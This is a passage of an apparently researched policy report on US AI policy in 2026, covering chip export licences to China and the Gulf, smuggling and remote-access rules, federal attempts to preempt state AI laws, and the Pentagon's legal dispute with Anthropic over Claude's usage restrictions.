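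Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had carried out a serious security review. However, Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences.

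Far fewer chips reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Other records show the same gap:

- In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, the company disclosed a February licence for "small amounts" of H200s. It had no revenue from them yet and did not know whether China would let them in.
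- By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy, but none had received a delivery. In July Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few.
- The first H200 sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).
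- By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. Its forecast for the following quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from the country, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports.

One per cent of $89 billion is $890 million. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, Nvidia would have delivered fewer than 30,000 H200s in that quarter, or about 3% of the number approved. This estimate excludes AMD's sales.

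Nvidia long reported its sales by where customers were billed, which can differ from where the chips go. Fortune (2025) reported that customers billed in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of sales in the quarter to July 2025, but Nvidia said the products almost always went elsewhere and that 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there came from customers based in the United States. A low sales figure for China therefore doesn't mean that few chips ended up there.

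### Whether the government may take a share

The Constitution forbids taxes and duties on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a harbour charge that exporters paid as a percentage of their cargo's value. It held that the charge was a tax, not a fee for services, because the amount did not reflect how much an exporter used the harbour. A 15% share of H20 revenue is likewise based on the value of the exports rather than the use of a service. The 2018 law that gives Commerce its licensing power also prohibits fees "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application.

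The administration could argue that Nvidia agreed to pay, so there was no tax, or that a payment on later sales has nothing to do with processing an application. The first defence is weak if Nvidia could not get a licence without agreeing, and the second relies on a narrow reading of a ban that Congress seems to have written broadly. If the 15% was a real condition of the licences, it was probably unlawful. It was also worth very little, at $9 million on $60 million of sales.

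For the H200, the administration collected money in a different way, through a tariff. The January rule eased the policy only for chips exported from the United States. Shipments to China from anywhere else still faced a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). A chip made in Taiwan therefore had to enter the United States for testing before it could go to China. On entry it incurred a new 25% tariff, which according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) used the same performance thresholds as the export rule. Nvidia told investors that H200s exported under the new licences would be subject to the tariff because of the required inspection.

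This arrangement is easier to defend, because Congress has let presidents tax imports on national-security grounds since 1962 and the tariff is formally a charge on imports. An opponent could make a serious argument that it is an export tax in substance, since the chips enter only to be re-exported. But only someone with a legal injury could bring that challenge. Nvidia and AMD would bear the cost most directly, and they need the government's goodwill for their next licence, so a court may never rule on either arrangement.

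### The Gulf and the exports programme

Trump toured the Gulf the same week that Commerce dropped the diffusion rule. The rule would have limited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) each to the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips over three years, unless a buyer got special authorisation. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus, and the Saudi state company Humain agreed to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

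The licences came months after the announcements. In November 2025 Commerce authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, on conditions about security and reporting. The GB300 is a generation newer than the H200 and more than twice as fast as the H100. Each company could therefore buy more computing power than the diffusion rule's basic limit would have allowed its whole country. Officials argued that the deals would tie the Gulf to American technology rather than China's. The Trump family's business ties in the region suggest another possible motive, but the licences contain no evidence about motives.

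The administration still kept control over chip exports to the Gulf. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, except for transactions involving only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An approved buyer can lose that status, which gives Washington leverage over the projects after the first chips arrive.

Commerce opened the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 by asking companies how it should work. The July order requires each package of chips, models and software to comply with export controls, so official support for a package does not replace a licence. The programme has no public sales total, and Nvidia's results don't provide one because they divide data-centre revenue by type of customer. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware) puts sales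 to the largest cloud companies at $60.1 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and sales to smaller clouds, industry and other businesses at $47.5 billion. Some of that second group may be foreign buyers whom the programme helped, but they would probably have wanted the chips anyway.

### Smuggling and rented computing

On the day of Trump's H200 announcement, federal prosecutors in Texas made public a smuggling case involving the same chip. The Justice Department said the smuggling network had exported or tried to export $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and that it had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* instead gives $160 million as the value of the chips seized. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious company. Prosecutors were in the awkward position of calling the chip a threat to national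 security on the day the president agreed to sell it, but the case did not legally contradict the announcement, because exporting an H200 without a licence was still a crime.

Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If all of them were H100s, which need about 1.5 kilowatts each with servers and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips. Newer models would mean fewer but more powerful chips. The estimate is second-hand and comes from one company's data, but even if the true figure is only a quarter as large, smugglers have supplied China with many more advanced chips than licensed sellers have. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that some of Nvidia's licence applications named possible smuggling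 fronts as intermediaries.

Chinese companies had the simpler option of renting chips in Malaysia or another third country. This was largely legal, since the chips never went to China and BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted such access from 19 November. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s or 86 Rubins, a low limit for training a frontier model. Linked sites count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its order. An exporter who cannot find out who the data centre's customers are must assume they are companies covered by the rule.

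The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that served Chinese customers above the limit before the rule came out has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or it risks losing future supplies. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which helps Chinese online shops and social media companies. BIS also claimed that a data centre whose computing goes mostly to one Chinese company had needed a licence all along. Holland & Knight reports that BIS told violators to report themselves.

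Exporters now also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials consider the risk of diversion there too high. The requirement does not apply to buyers that have their headquarters or parent company in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. This protects against diversion, but it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in countries where the exports programme is meant to build goodwill.

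Huang had resigned on 12 November, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* connects the rule to concerns that followed reports of his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The scandal may explain why the rule came out that week, but it does not explain the rule's contents well. Officials can hardly have drafted such a technical rule in three or four days, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls it "long-awaited". Trump did not turn against chip sales in general, and when asked about them, he defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing".

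BIS (2026) gave an unusual clue to who did want the rule when its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally attribute their own regulations to others. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the phrase as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. That is the most natural reading, and it would mean that the department with legal authority over exports lost an argument about how to use that authority. This reading also fits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in AI policy in 2026. The announcement doesn't show what Bessent or anyone else said to Trump, or whether Trump took part.

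### What Congress tried to do

WilmerHale also doubts that BIS had the power to regulate rented computing. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026 but has not become law, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. A data-centre company that challenged the rule could quote the bureau's earlier advice, though the rule is easier to defend where it controls the shipment of the chips themselves.

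Other bills would have taken discretion away from the president. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate put a version in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law in December. The January rule partly revived the idea by requiring exporters to certify that American customers won't wait longer because of sales to China. The similarity suggests that officials borrowed from the bill or wanted to answer its supporters. If so, the senators behind the provision still influenced the policy, but BIS can waive or rewrite the certification requirement, which it couldn't do with a statute.

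Mast's own bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress block individual chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales. His committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, which shows that many Republicans disagreed with Trump on chip sales to China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, which addresses smuggling more directly. Publishing the licence data needed no vote in Congress, and it may have put more pressure on the administration than the bills did.

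### How much computing power China would gain

Estimates of the effect on China vary with what they count. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates that the January rule would let China buy about 900,000 H200-class chips, twice what its own industry could make in 2026. Under the 50% cap, this would require American customers to have received about 1.8 million such chips. The estimate is a legal maximum, though BIS approved almost exactly that number. Comparing chip counts is also unreliable when the chips differ in quality.

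If every approved chip had been delivered, China would have gained the processing power of 100,000 to 130,000 Rubin chips, depending on the mix of Nvidia and AMD products. That is substantial for one country's AI industry but much less than Nvidia's other customers are getting. Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments, which implies about 200,000 chips even at a high estimate of $100,000 each.

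### Dependence or a gift

Huang and several officials have argued that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. In their view, Chinese developers who can buy American chips will write their software for those chips, and Huawei will have fewer customers and less money to improve its own. They also argue that a ban would guarantee Huawei the whole market. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to be "addicted" to American technology.

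Opponents reply that computing power is the main American advantage over China in AI, and that the administration was selling it. They argue that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, because its government decided to do so years ago, so imported chips would help Chinese developers now without slowing Huawei.

The sales figures are evidence against the dependence argument, which assumes that China will buy chips when it can. Chinese companies bought $4.6 billion of H20s in one quarter of 2025, but after the US government stopped those sales and then allowed them again, China bought almost nothing. In December 2025, days after Trump's H200 announcement, David Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies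 still wanted them, even if some asked for more than they needed, so Beijing seems to have been the obstacle. The April 2025 ban may have damaged the strategy before the administration seriously tried it, because it gave Beijing good reason to avoid depending on products that Washington could cut off overnight.

Defenders of the strategy can argue that Beijing's refusal proves it was sound, since China would not turn down chips that only helped it. They may be right, but even if so, the policy can't work without Beijing's consent.

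The opponents' argument is stronger, although the harm they predicted has mostly not happened because few licensed chips were delivered. Their case depends on what would follow if Beijing relented, and the approvals show that BIS was willing to license a large quantity. If Introl's figure for Chinese output is sound, they are also right that the chips would matter, since BIS approved about twice as many as China's own industry could make in 2026. But if SemiAnalysis's estimate is right, about as many restricted chips have reached China by evasion as BIS approved for sale, so anyone worried about the American lead should care at least as much about smuggling and rented capacity as about licences.

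Nvidia has also argued that sales to China support the American economy. They do, as any sale does, but the company has not needed China sales in order to grow. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, and expected $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China.

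## State AI laws and Congress in votes and lawsuits

Members of Congress tried to limit the chip exports the president could allow. The president needs Congress to override state AI laws because he cannot do so by executive order, and so far Congress has not done it.

States have kept legislating in the meantime. They enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, according to the tracking firm Multistate.ai, cited by S&P Global. The administration wants one light national standard instead, and it mostly objects to two kinds of state law.

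Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place, a home or medical care. It required developers to disclose information about these systems and reduce the risk of biased results (LexisNexis, *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More*, 2026). The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for finding and managing severe risks, and to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

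Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most and may drive some services out of certain states (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His complaint is fair for laws like Colorado's, which also applied to businesses that merely used AI. It is much weaker for the frontier laws, because their main duties fall on a handful of very large developers and the documents they require are similar from state to state.

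### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill by one vote, but members were voting on the whole package, so the result is very weak evidence of support for the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

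Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for internet connections. His text added $500 million to the fund. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was campaigning against the provision. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she warned that the government could also take back money it had already committed to states and reissue it with the AI condition attached. If she was right, a state would have risked its whole broadband grant by enforcing an AI law, but Cruz disputed that the condition could reach money already committed.

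Opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about how the ban would affect state laws on children's safety and privacy. She agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025.

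That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep it, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Once the compromise had failed, the ban's supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. The failed compromise is better evidence of how strong the opposition was. Cruz had a Republican majority and the support of the White House advisers Sacks and Kratsios, and the ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Yet he apparently could not find a majority for even a five-year ban.

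In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried again, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump publicly encouraged them, but they gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. The attempt never reached a vote, so there is no roll call of who would have opposed it.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In it, he complains of "50 discordant" state standards and names only one state law, Colorado's. He gave federal agencies five tasks and told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

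| Instruction | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; no court ruling against a state |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in late April; no sign of it since |
| Broadband money withheld from states on that list | 11 March 2026 | No state appears to have lost money |
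| Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | No deadline without a list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; not final |
| Draft law for Congress | None | Legislative framework on 20 March; no law |

Much of this depends on the Commerce list, which would identify laws for the Justice Department to consider challenging, determine which states lose broadband money and start the communications commission's timetable. Jenner & Block (2026), a law firm, noted in the spring that Commerce had not yet published it. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) named an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement as the main federal attempts to override state laws, and did not mention a list. There is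 no public explanation for the delay, but Commerce may have found it awkward to name the laws of Republican states or may have had other priorities.

The order is better evidence of Sacks's influence than most presidential texts. Each of the six sections that assign work gives him a role as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. He was to be consulted on lawsuits, the list, grants and both commissions' work, and to write the draft law with Kratsios. Officials who expect to carry out an order often help write it, so this doesn't establish that he changed Trump's mind. But he and Kratsios had backed a pause that failed in the Senate in July, and five months later Trump ordered about as much of it as a president can without Congress.

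The concerns of Mike Davis, a conservative activist outside the government, also shaped what the White House offered in exchange for preemption, though they did not stop it from asking for preemption. Davis had coined the "4 Cs" of "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). Trump wrote that a national law should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. The two lists match item by item if preventing censorship stands for protecting conservatives. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the drafters may have picked up the slogan second-hand.

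### Colorado's law in court

Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The order had suggested arguing that state laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. In Colorado the department instead relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describe two claims:

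- Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, such as a hiring tool that rejects more women. The department argued that a company could comply only by treating people differently according to race or sex.
- Colorado exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity, which the department argued was itself unlawful discrimination.

The department's first claim is too broad. Federal employment law has long prohibited some practices that have unequal effects, even without intent to discriminate, so a court that accepted the claim in full would also endanger a federal statute. The second claim is stronger because the Supreme Court has become hostile to racial preferences, but a judge who agreed with it could strike down the exemption and leave the rest of the act in force.

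Neither claim would help much against California or New York, because publishing a safety plan does not involve treating anyone differently by race. Those states are more vulnerable to the argument that forced disclosure violates free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. California can reply that a safety framework is factual information about a product, which governments have more freedom to require.

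No court ruled on the dispute. On 14 May Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement for the act that relies mainly on notices to the public and drops what the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration got much of what it wanted three weeks after it intervened, but the lawsuit probably only added urgency to a retreat that was already under way. Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and Colorado's legislators had already postponed it once.

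In October the Justice Department merged the AI task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the new body took over the old one's cases and staff. It can still sue states, but its stated purpose is broader, and the memo that created it emphasizes misuse of AI by foreign governments and criminals.

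### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, after a 2–0 vote. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In Arnold & Porter's (2026) summary, the commission reasoned that a company deceives users if it secretly steers an AI system's answers towards goals other than those they asked for or would reasonably expect. Under this argument, federal law overrides a state law that forces a company to do this, because section 5 forbids it. The FTC (2026) called a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

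The theory works only where a state requires a company to adjust its model and also prevents it from disclosing the adjustment. Otherwise, a lender could adjust its model to comply with a state discrimination law and tell its customers so. It would obey the state without deceiving anyone, and there would be no conflict. The Colorado act that prompted the proposal was itself largely about disclosure.

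The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, objected to the theory on different grounds. It argued that the commission would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough, and that disclaimers would make this worse. It also argued that the commission has no power to override state laws that Congress has left alone, and that the statement's vagueness would let officials pressure companies informally. Such pressure doesn't depend on how a court would rule. The law firm Steptoe points out that the statement is guidance, not a rule, so a judge need not follow it, but a company's lawyers may prefer not to test it.

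### Broadband money

Trump's order told the Commerce Department to withhold broadband "non-deployment funds", the money not committed to building networks, from states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". S&P Global put these funds at about $21 billion, roughly the same as the amount committed to building networks. The law may not allow the department to withhold much, because grant conditions must be unambiguous and Congress did not mention AI when it created the programme in 2021.

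The Senate's vote weakens Trump's claim that he already had the power to impose an AI condition on this fund. Cruz had proposed such a condition, and senators removed it five months before Trump told Commerce to impose one. A state would surely quote the 99–1 vote in court as proof that Trump was acting against the will of Congress. The vote wouldn't settle the case, because judges are wary of reading a command into a failed proposal and have limited power to review decisions about this money.

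### A letter to Utah

The administration may have had more effect by simply telling state legislators to stop. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House and a former Google sales manager, proposed a frontier AI bill. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, for popular chatbots that minors might use, publish plans to protect children. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

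On 12 February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Two months earlier Trump's order had listed child safety among the subjects that a national law should leave to the states, but that exception bound only the advisers drafting the proposal for Congress, so it did not stop the White House from opposing a state bill with a child-safety section.

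The letter probably mattered, since the bill had met no resistance until then and Utah's leaders belong to the president's party. It is harder to say how many other bills such pressure stopped, because legislators drop bills for many reasons and most don't receive a letter that later becomes public. By mid-2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year. Tech Policy Press (2026) suggested that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without greatly reducing the number of laws.

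### The March framework and the bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its legislative framework, which asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, as well as their zoning powers over data centres and control of their own use of AI. The White House also sought protections for children, electricity customers and people whose voice or face is copied with AI. It opposed creating a federal body to regulate AI and left the question of training on copyrighted work to the courts.

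Blackburn offered a bill to go with it, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Eight months earlier, she had led the revolt against the moratorium because it would have preempted state laws without protecting children and artists. She was willing to override state laws once a bill protected both groups.

On 4 June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a different bargain. Their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate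 AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

States could still have regulated how people use AI, but use is hard to separate from development. If a state requires employers to use only hiring tools that pass a bias test, a developer could argue that the test dictates how it builds the tool. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that companies would "weaponize" the provision in court. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would preempt so much state law.

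The sponsors then split up the draft. Eleven bills containing most of the less disputed material passed the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July with narrower preemption. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Those are also the main subjects of the California and New York laws, so the narrower text would still have blocked much of what those two states wanted to do.

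Senators from both parties were also negotiating. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a safety bill within a week. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three serious frontier bills before Congress. The only one with sponsors from both parties was in the House.

By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and Trahan had revised her position. Under the outline she published on 19 November, federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

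| Proposal | What developers would owe | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz moratorium, June 2025 | Nothing new | States that take the money stop enforcing AI laws for ten years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Mostly specific protections, with no new regulator | "Unduly burdensome" AI laws fall |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans and audits every six months | No state rules on building models for three years |
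| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and independent review | No new state duties in those areas |
| FRONTIER Act outline, November 2026 | The same, with wider reporting | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Federal approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government testing inside companies, and liability for harm | Stronger state laws survive |

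On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system for the most advanced models. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act, which would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

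A floor appeals to states more than a ceiling, but it would also produce disputes. If New York required faster incident reports than the federal law but no audits, a court or an agency would have to decide whether New York's law as a whole was "more protective" or compare the two laws provision by provision. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, so a floor would deny the industry most of what it wanted from a national law.

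### Republicans who broke with the White House

Recorded votes on preemption are rare, and the only clear one went against the administration. Sacks and Kratsios failed to win a majority of senators but succeeded when they needed only the president's signature. Even the sponsors of the most favorable bills kept adding obligations to attract support, which suggests that preemption alone also lacked the votes to pass the House, though nobody has counted them.

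Republicans resisted for different reasons. Axios (2025) reported after the moratorium vote that some senators thought their own states had good AI rules or worried about their states' broadband grants. The 17 governors were defending their states' power to legislate. Obernolte agrees with the White House about preemption but would add binding duties. Maloy, who represents Utah, has backed a bill that would regulate developers more strictly than any state does and leave stronger state laws in place.

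These disagreements weaken the Republican opposition as a bloc. The White House won back Blackburn by adding protections to its proposal, but the same offer would not satisfy a governor who objects to federal control or a member of Congress who fears a catastrophe. Strict federal safety rules might satisfy Maloy but lose the members who wanted preemption to reduce regulation.

After opposing the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary on 23 June, with 69.5% of the vote. Local issues may have decided the race, so the result does not necessarily show support for his AI bill. He opposes the three-year freeze, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and plans to bring the bill back in Utah's next session.

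## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in the court record

Unlike the Colorado case, the administration's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, produced rulings from two federal courts, which reached different conclusions. The litigation also disclosed emails, internal memos and sworn statements of a kind that outsiders seldom see so soon after a presidential decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of them. In it, Judge Rita Lin decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favour.

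### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed some uses that its ordinary terms forbade, such as offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

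In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording to be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand was not aimed only at Anthropic. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, an objection that better models might remove. He objected to surveillance uses on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing statutes were not written to address. If that is right, a promise to use Claude lawfully offers little protection. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

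Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a sworn statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency.

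As an alternative, Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He never did, so no court decided whether the act allows this. The government is best known for using the act to make companies fill its orders before those of other customers, whereas Hegseth wanted a product on terms that Anthropic did not offer.

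### From the ultimatum to the rulings

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

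Agencies treated Trump's post as an executive order, although neither post was one. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 2 March that his department was doing the same. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

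Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. In a preliminary ruling on 26 March, Lin blocked the posts and one of the designations, calling the government's action "Orwellian" and "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* reports. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

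On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The final rulings came in August and September.

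| | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system or product | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
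| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

### What the designation statutes require

Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that hostile suppliers would hide malicious code in military systems. Judge Lin held that it covers covert acts, not open insistence on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, provided it while he was negotiating the contract with Amodei. Michael replied that a reorganisation had given his office that job.

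The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, and it argued that he could not have meant the ban literally.

The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the majority's view that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, whatever its motive. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

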